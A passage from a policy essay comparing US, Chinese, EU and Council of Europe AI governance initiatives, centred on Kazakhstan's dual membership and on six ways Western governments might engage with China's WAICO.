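Kazakhstan may be the first country to need that argument. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British think tank RUSI, notes that none of the other 24 Pax Silica signatories had signed the WAICO agreement. It explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

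Pax Silica and WAICO offer Kazakhstan different things. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, expects investment and technology transfer from Pax Silica, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. In The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), he presents WAICO partly as a chance to help shape international AI rules. Kazakhstan also has money at stake with both sides. Its government has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

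Expelling Kazakhstan would hurt the United States too. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). This gives Kazakhstan more freedom to defy Washington than most countries its size have.

So far Kazakhstan has not backed down. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days after Reuters described the letter, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build a joint AI research platform. Sytnik points out that the WAICO agreement allows members to belong to other groups, so Kazakhstan has broken no formal rule.

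Washington has a legitimate worry. If an American company put its best chips in a Kazakh data centre, and Chinese engineers worked there under a WAICO project, they might learn something that American export controls are meant to keep from them. But a Kazakh official who attends a WAICO course on AI in farming poses no such risk. The Times of Central Asia suggests asking what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects specific Pax Silica projects. This seems much more sensible than banning countries from joining both, since Washington could restrict access to the chips and ignore the farming course.

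In this respect China's initiative is more liberal than America's, but its tolerance is probably self-interested too. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. If China had more allies, it might also ask them to choose.

### The EU's rules for other people's companies

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, and in some cases to foreign systems whose results people use there. The EU has about 450 million people, so a foreign company may find it cheaper to build one product that meets European rules than to build two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. Other governments also copy European laws, as Brazil did with its data protection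 law of 2018.

The EU therefore gains influence over AI abroad without negotiating with anyone, and European companies compete under rules written with them in mind. A Brazilian user may get a safer product. But a start-up in Nairobi has to pay for lawyers and paperwork if it wants European customers, and Kenyans had no vote on the law. Once Togo ratifies the WAICO agreement, it will have more formal power over WAICO's standards than it has ever had over the AI Act.

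SIIA, an American industry group, complained of "discriminatory tech legislation targeting US companies" in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024). It had an obvious interest in saying so, though that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

The AI Act also limits what European governments may do, which is harder to explain as commercial self-interest. Werbach notes that it prohibits social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour, and the indiscriminate use of biometric identification by police. Both could help a government that wanted more control over its citizens.

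The Act's bans cover the European market, so they don't stop a European company from selling a forbidden system to a foreign police force. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology, including facial recognition, to Chinese public bodies.

### A human rights treaty with exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Georgia signed on the first day. Georgia also signed the WAICO agreement two years later.

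The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) commits governments to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an AI system violates someone's rights, that person should have an effective way to complain and enough information to contest the decision. Each government must report on what it has done, first within two years of becoming a party and then periodically.

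The exemptions cover much of what governments and companies care about most:

- **Defence.** The convention does not apply to it at all.
- **National security.** Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international human rights law.
- **Private companies.** The convention covers companies acting for a public authority. For all others, a government may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures".
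- **Research.** The convention mostly leaves out systems that are not yet available for use.

If a welfare office uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, a claimant whose rights the system violates should be able to complain. But a government can exclude similar software from the treaty when its intelligence agency uses it to decide whose phone calls to record.

Much of American industry wanted the exemption for companies. In a January 2024 letter to the US secretary of state, it argued that binding standards for private industry would jeopardise America's "political and economic leadership" in AI. The letter doesn't prove that lobbying changed the text.

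Even with these gaps, the convention requires more of governments than WAICO does. The convention's members can restrict the participation of a country that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. WAICO's agreement rules out political conditions of this kind.

| Initiative | What its sponsors gain | What others gain | What others give up |
|---|---|---|---|
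| American AI exports | Sales and leverage over users | Advanced technology, finance and technical help | Some independence from Washington |
| Pax Silica | Minerals and coordinated controls | Investment and faster shipping | Possibly, membership of WAICO |
| EU AI Act | Influence over foreign products | Safer products and a law to copy | Compliance costs, without a vote |
| Council of Europe convention | Wider acceptance of its human rights standards | Remedies and regular reporting | Some freedom in using AI, mostly outside defence and security |
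| WAICO | Discourse power and users for Chinese AI | Training, technology and a vote | Annual contributions and some independence from Chinese suppliers |

### What does the comparison prove?

Self-interest alone isn't a reason to reject a proposal, because selfish proposals can do a lot of good. The internet is probably the best example. Basu compares China's aims for AI rules with how the United States shaped a liberal internet that spread democratic values and also benefited Western companies. American companies such as Google and Facebook could reach users in most countries without government permission, and billions of people got free email, search and a way to talk to strangers abroad.

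The argument from symmetry is that a government that excuses self-interest in its allies can't treat it as disqualifying in China. A critic could stay consistent by rejecting every self-interested proposal, but not even Beijing does that. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that Chinese representatives joined a consensus statement by G20 innovation ministers on 2 September 2026. The United States held the G20 presidency and wanted the statement's endorsement of pro-innovation policy and intellectual property.

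A better reply is that some interests are worse than others. Wanting to sell chips is different from wanting to make censorship respectable. That is true, but a critic who says this is objecting to what China wants and might achieve rather than to self-interest itself, so she needs evidence about the effects of each proposal.

Western and Chinese proposals could also be equally self-interested without being equally good, because governments with the same motive can differ in how much their proposals benefit others.

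### Rights protection

On paper, the European proposals protect rights much better than the others. The Council of Europe convention has detailed provisions on privacy, discrimination and remedies, while the Pax Silica declaration contains no human rights protections. WAICO aims for "human-centred" AI, but this gives individuals no grounds for complaint if a government ignores it. That is a good reason to prefer the convention to WAICO, but not to prefer Pax Silica to WAICO.

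How governments use AI at home matters too. Werbach describes how China has used AI to enforce its policies towards the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He also notes that American immigration police are pushing to use facial recognition, and that the Trump administration has combined government data from different agencies. He thinks the United States may end up closer to China on government uses of AI than to most other Western democracies. None of his American examples is comparable to the repression in Xinjiang, but they weaken Washington's claim to offer a model.

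### Courts and newspapers

The strongest Western advantage is that outsiders are more likely to discover abuses and sometimes to stop them. In 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this, and Congress then ended the bulk collection. Chinese newspapers could not have published such a story, and no Chinese court would have ruled against the security services. Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th and China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025.

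An independent press therefore provides some monitoring that nobody has to negotiate. In the earlier worked example, this should raise *p*, the probability that a government complies, because officials who break a promise are more likely to be caught.

The record has serious gaps. The United States charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia ever since. The American ruling did little for foreigners, although in 2015 and 2020 the EU's top court struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. Pax Silica also includes countries with poor records on press freedom. Israel, a founding member, held 43 journalists in custody in December 2024, second only to China's 50, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

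### Outside scrutiny

Neither camp is consistently open to inspection. The Council of Europe requires regular reports and provides for public hearings, but the Pax Silica declaration has no procedure for checking whether its members keep their promises. WAICO has no independent scientific panel and doesn't have to disclose its donors. The United States, unlike China, voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

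Chinese technology is in one way easier to examine than American technology. Outsiders can test an open-weight model like Kimi K3 for as long as they like, but they can usually test a closed American model only on the company's terms. Zweifel-Keegan points out that open models still don't reveal their training data or methods. Outsiders can see that a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but they may not be able to tell how its developers made it do so.

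### Freedom to leave

Leaving any of these groups is legally easy. A WAICO member has to give a year's notice, and Pax Silica's declaration is not binding. Council of Europe treaties normally let a country withdraw after a few months.

Dependence on a supplier is harder to escape. A country that runs its tax system on a foreign company's model may need years to replace it, whatever treaties it has signed. Open Chinese models have an advantage here, because a copy on a local server keeps working if relations with Beijing worsen. The Anthropic order showed how quickly users of a closed model can lose access.

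But China has its own ways to apply pressure. It used its near-monopoly on some critical minerals as leverage in the tariff war with the United States, and it has considered restricting foreign access to its best AI models. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Business Standard that countries like Britain and Germany also depend on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" for advanced AI.

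### How other governments rank the differences

A government outside both camps may prioritize these things differently. Bobur Khodjaev, an adviser to Uzbekistan's president, said in August 2026 that American companies had the most advanced chips and models and that Chinese open models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he added. Saudi Arabia already combines the two, with a platform that its AI company Humain built on a Chinese open model and a deal with Nvidia for American chips.

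Many developers have made a similar choice without waiting for their governments. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. China has also funded projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research group.

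This ranking is often reasonable. If an American model wrongly rejects a loan application from a farmer in Uzbekistan, American courts offer him little, but a model that he can afford and use in Uzbek might help him this year. His government may care less about the freedom of the American press than about a model's price.

But a government doesn't always rank these differences as its citizens would. Officials in an authoritarian state may like a surveillance system because nobody can complain about it, while a local journalist may think complaint procedures are worth paying for. Western governments can fairly point this out when an autocrat says he only wants affordable technology.

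They can't say it of Indonesia, a democracy that has signed the WAICO agreement. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system".

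## Which forms of engagement keep the benefits and limit the costs?

A Western government can respond to China's AI proposals in at least six ways. It can refuse to take part, make developing countries a better offer, work through the UN, talk to Beijing about a few specific dangers, observe WAICO, or join it. Narrow talks probably add the most safety with the fewest drawbacks, and joining WAICO alone is probably the worst trade-off. Most of these options are compatible. For example, a government could discuss escaped AI agents with Chinese officials and train Kenyan engineers while staying out of WAICO.

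### Joining

Nature's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) is the best-known argument for joining the global body that China has proposed to coordinate AI regulation. The journal's editors thought that such a body was in every country's interest and that governments "should get on board". They pointed out that AI models fail in unpredictable ways and can help criminals, while the United States has no national AI law and leaves fiercely competing companies to regulate themselves.

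This complaint still has some merit where it concerns the United States. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

The editorial's case for WAICO itself has held up less well. The editorial appeared more than six months before the signing ceremony, when governments that took its advice could still have argued over the treaty. It also described a body that would coordinate regulation, but most of WAICO's purposes concern development. Veronika Blablová offers a better argument today. She told CEIAS that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models, which more and more countries use. There is no sign so far that WAICO will encourage such testing.

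Alex Colville responded to Nature in an article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. He noted that China's 2017 national AI plan put raising the country's international status ahead of security and economic growth. According to an official commentary on a more recent safety framework, the framework would help to "gain international trust" and prepare for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville also doubts that Chinese rules work as well in practice as their wording suggests. Local officials have often ignored safety when Beijing wanted growth, and China already had standards for self-driving cars when a company's test vehicle ran over two pedestrians in Hunan in 2025.

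He concluded that China "has to be at the table" but questioned whether it should lead. That seems right, and it counts against WAICO more than against other kinds of engagement. On paper no country leads WAICO, but it is based in Shanghai and China is setting it up.

### A better offer

Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative US think tank, wants Washington to compete with China. In *How the US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, he and Lai argue that the more Chinese chips, cloud services and models a country adopts, the harder it becomes to stop using them.

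They don't propose a boycott. They want AI Spark, an American programme that was still taking shape when they wrote in July 2026, to offer trusted partners everything from chips and reliable electricity to training and regulatory advice, starting in Southeast Asia. A new fund would help pay for it. The aim would be to give countries "a meaningful choice" rather than force them to pick a side. The State Department's draft letter to Pax Silica's partners, which came to light a few weeks later, would do more or less the opposite.

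Cronin and Lai admit that existing American programmes mostly help American suppliers. Okolo had already explained that this isn't enough, because many developing countries want their own researchers, regulators and data centres. She compares two American deals. In one, the US government offered up to $150 million to expand medical deliveries by the American company Zipline, but only if indebted African governments signed contracts worth $400 million. In the other, an American development agency invested $90 million in Cassava Technologies, an African company that uses Nvidia's technology to build computing capacity on the continent. Okolo prefers the second because Africans own what it pays for.

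A rival offer does little for safety if it only involves selling more AI. But Okolo also wants the United States to pay for training local AI auditors, which could help a lot. An auditor in Nairobi who can test models for dangerous abilities can test both Chinese and American ones without Beijing's permission.

The weak point is that partnerships may be hard to sustain. Okolo thinks they need to last for decades, but the United States has just closed many of its own. Cronin and Lai don't estimate what their plan would cost.

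### Refusing

The case for refusal is mostly about free expression and who writes the rules. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warn that China is exporting its model of AI governance and that democracies may let others define the future of speech. An Australian commentary in The Strategist, *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, compares AI with the 5G equipment, drones and smart cars that China already sells worldwide. It concludes that democracies "cannot afford for it to succeed similarly with AI".

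According to the same commentary, China's efforts to govern other fields have not always succeeded. This makes refusal less risky, because nobody needs to hurry into a body that may come to nothing. But a government that refuses all dealings with China also gives up warnings about accidents, and taking a phone call doesn't mean endorsing censorship. Even Michael Caster, whose objections to WAICO are among the strongest, told CEIAS that dismissing China's bid has serious downsides. He wants Europe to watch closely which countries follow Serbia. Refusing to join WAICO therefore makes sense, but there is very little case for refusing all engagement.

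### The United Nations

António Guterres, the most prominent advocate for the UN's role in AI governance, also welcomed WAICO in Shanghai, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. He evidently doesn't think governments have to choose between the UN and WAICO.

China already belongs to the UN, so meeting its diplomats there adds almost nothing to its standing. But authoritarian governments can win votes there. Kommersant reports that in November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it. The resolution does say that human rights must be respected throughout an AI system's life, and 99 governments opposed it or abstained. Still, the vote is evidence that authoritarian governments can set the agenda at the UN,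 which weakens one argument for preferring it.

The UN's larger problem is that it can't do much about advanced AI while Washington and Beijing disagree. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion whose participants expected little from the General Assembly unless the two countries first worked together on specific problems. Their examples were incidents involving open-weight models and the reporting of risks to the financial system. One participant saw the UN's role as coordinating what other institutions do, which is useful but depends on those institutions doing the work.

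### Narrow talks

Some Chinese scholars also favour bilateral talks. *Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS) in Beijing, calls for American and Chinese officials to discuss safety standards, crisis communication and risk evaluation even while the two countries compete. Such talks don't require a shared political philosophy, and neither side can impose an agenda on the other.

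The talks also don't have to aim at a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment sees another option in the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Its creation showed that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a formal agreement. Foreign scientists can use it to discuss catastrophic risks and learn how Chinese thinking is changing. If a British institute and its Chinese counterpart compared methods for detecting a model that deceives its testers, they would benefit from how little attention the work would attract.

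The official US–China AI dialogue has so far produced few promises that anyone can check, so the case for narrow talks rests more on their potential than on their results. Narrow talks also exclude every other country that an American or Chinese AI accident might harm.

### Observing

Few people publicly argue for observer status, which SESEC notes is open to any non-member state if WAICO's council agrees. An observer could warn its companies, or other governments, about bad tests while WAICO is still drafting them.

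How much an observer sees will depend on rules that WAICO's council may not have written yet. Observer status can also come with conditions. The Arctic Council, which admitted China as an observer in 2013, requires observers to recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty and rights in the region, and they can't put more money into any project than the Arctic states do. WAICO could ask observers to endorse its principles. A Western government should read that wording before applying, since it might end up signing the same language it had stayed out of WAICO to avoid.

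### Safeguards

Under the earlier break-even formula, a safeguard helps if it makes Chinese compliance more likely or reduces the influence a government loses by taking part. It can also make a mistake easier to undo.

**Written reservations** reduce the risk that engagement will legitimize China's political controls. When the United States ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it declared that the article banning war propaganda and incitement to hatred would not require it to restrict free speech. A government could likewise accept tests of whether a chatbot helps with weapons and reject tests for political content. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* treats China's ideological controls as unacceptable but favors considering the rest of its AI law separately.

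A reservation to the founding treaty of an organisation is harder to make. Under the general law of treaties, the organisation itself has to accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise, so WAICO's council could reject it. Objecting to later decisions may also reduce a government's influence over them. FAO's *APHCA Agreement*, which governs a livestock commission for Asia and the Pacific, lets a member opt out of a recommendation by objecting within 90 days. The member then can't sit on any body that the commission sets up to carry the recommendation out. Newspapers also usually report that a government signed without mentioning its caveats.

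**Limiting talks to a list of specific dangers** keeps contested subjects out of the discussion, which limits how much the talks legitimize Beijing and let it set the agenda. Beijing could hardly call such a list hostile, since Xi has asked for better measures "to forestall loss of control" in a speech that MIRI quotes.

The best precedent is probably the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to stop dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. It didn't deal with communism, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. But its rules didn't cover submerged submarines, and in February 1992 an American submarine collided with a Russian one in the Barents Sea. An AI agreement that covered only released models would similarly leave out unreleased ones. Keeping talks narrow also doesn't protect them from wider disputes. China and the United States made a related maritime agreement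 in 1998, but Beijing cancelled meetings under it in August 2022, when it also suspended the military hotline.

**Commitments that outsiders can check** make cheating riskier. China has accepted such checks in finance as a member of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and sends foreign assessors to see whether members follow them. The FATF's public 2019 report on China criticised, among other things, how little the authorities knew about who really owned Chinese companies. This is a fairly encouraging precedent for AI testing, although a bank's records are easier to examine than a company's internal AI model.

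Checking compliance can do harm if the rule itself is open to abuse. Several governments have used the FATF's rules on terrorist financing as a pretext to harass charities and campaign groups, as the FATF has acknowledged. Similarly, an AI inspector might confirm that a country can trace every chatbot user, an ability that those users may not want it to have.

**Joining as a group** gives Western governments more power over the agenda if they agree on their terms first. They might ask for an independent scientific panel, a public register of donors and a long comment period for drafts. When European countries joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank one after another, each announcement weakened the next country's bargaining position.

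The form of entry matters a great deal for the EU because it can determine how many votes Europe has. The EU joined the Marrakesh Treaty, which helps blind people get books, in its own name. None of its member states ratified the treaty separately, so the EU has one vote and they attend as observers (KEI, 2024). The UN food agency's rules prescribe the same arrangement when a bloc joins without its members and every other party has one vote (Overheid.nl, 2003). If WAICO adopted this arrangement and the EU joined without its member states, Europe would have one vote instead of 27.

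A group of countries also loses voting power by waiting to join. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House that Beijing plans to expand WAICO greatly, mostly in the Global South. The 31 Western entrants imagined earlier could block a decision by themselves only while WAICO had no more than 61 other members.

**Review dates** make a government decide whether to continue an arrangement, so that a useless or harmful one doesn't continue out of habit. The United States and China signed a science agreement in 1979 and renewed it roughly every five years. Washington wanted changes when it came up for renewal in 2023. After two short extensions and a lapse, the two governments signed a narrower version in December 2024 that covers basic research but not critical and emerging technologies. The deadline gave American officials a chance to fix the agreement, but scientists spent more than a year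 not knowing whether it would survive. A deadline can also give Beijing leverage if the other side needs the arrangement more.

**Exit clauses** limit the damage from a bad decision. Italy, the only G7 country to join the Belt and Road programme, signed a memorandum in March 2019 that would renew automatically after five years unless either side gave three months' notice. Italy quietly gave notice in December 2023 and signed a new cooperation plan with China the following July, which shows that a country can leave a Chinese initiative without a rupture. But if a country left WAICO, the standards it had helped to pass would remain, and its engineers would still be trained on Chinese systems. An exit clause would also let China leave, which matters if any of the agreement is worth keeping.

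A government that signed in Shanghai can protect itself more simply by waiting for the council's rules of procedure and ratifying only if it likes them, but it has no vote on those rules while it waits.

### The six courses compared

In the table, E marks entries based mainly on evidence, such as a treaty text, a vote or past conduct, and J marks entries based mainly on judgement. "Agenda-setting cost" means influence over AI rules that a government cedes to China or its allies. The ratings assume a single Western government acting without special safeguards.

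| Course | Safety benefit | Legitimization cost | Agenda-setting cost | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all dealings | None (J) | None (J) | Small so far (E), but may grow (J) | Easy, though WAICO's council must approve late entrants (E) |
| Make a rival offer | Small, or moderate if it pays for auditors (J) | None (J) | None, and it may reduce China's influence (J) | Easy for the donor and painful for partners, as the closure of USAID showed (E) |
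| Work through the UN | Small: shared evidence but no limits on AI (E) | Very low, since China is already a member (E) | Moderate, as the Russian resolution showed (E) | Easy (E) |
| Hold narrow bilateral talks | Potentially the largest (J), but little to show yet (E) | Low (J) | Low, since both sides must accept the agenda (E) | Very easy, for Beijing too (E) |
| Observe WAICO | Small, mostly early information (J) | Low to moderate (J) | Moderate, since observers normally have no vote (J) | Probably easy (J) |
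| Join WAICO | None so far (E) | High (J) | High for a lone member (J) | Slow, with a year's notice (E) |

The ratings for safety benefit and legitimization cost, the two columns people argue about most, rest mostly on judgement. The evidence on procedure is much better. A critic who thinks prestige matters more than these ratings imply could reasonably rank observer status below refusal, and no experiment or vote would prove her wrong.

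### Washington, Brussels and a middle power

The United States has more reason than any other country to talk to China directly, because the two have most of the dangerous models and either could mistake the other's accident for an attack. It has the least reason to join WAICO, because its membership would add more to the organisation's prestige than any other country's, and it can already raise safety with China in private. American participation would also be unusually valuable at the UN, since Tanner and colleagues report general agreement that American engagement improves any forum's chances. A rival American offer would help too if buyers could trust it, but many Pax Silica partners have asked for reassurance that they will keep access to American models after the summer's restrictions.

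The EU can't replace the American channel, since few of the most advanced models come from European companies. Its advantages are its market and its experience with rules. *AI and Technical Standardization*, from the French think tank Ifri, recommends keeping international AI standards in established bodies such as ISO and the IEC. China is active in both, so the EU would still be engaging with it, but under procedures that Beijing didn't design. *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (Hoxtell 2025) urges the EU to make more use of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is open to countries outside Europe and which Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Observing WAICO might give the EU some additional information, but as a member of Pax Silica it would first have to find out whether Washington counts observing as "substantively engaging".

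Observing looks like a better choice for a middle power such as Singapore or Norway than for the United States, because a middle power has less prestige to lend and fewer alternatives. Middle powers also have a particular interest in accident warnings, because the US–China channel doesn't oblige either country to tell anyone else. They could ask both countries for the same promise to warn them. Membership may be sensible for a developing country that wants training and computing power, especially if it also keeps its American and European partners.

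Singapore will be an early test. It was still undecided about WAICO when Sytnik wrote in September, and it takes over the chair of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN at the end of 2026. If it observes WAICO and reports openly on what it is allowed to see, other governments will be able to base that row of the table on evidence rather than judgement.
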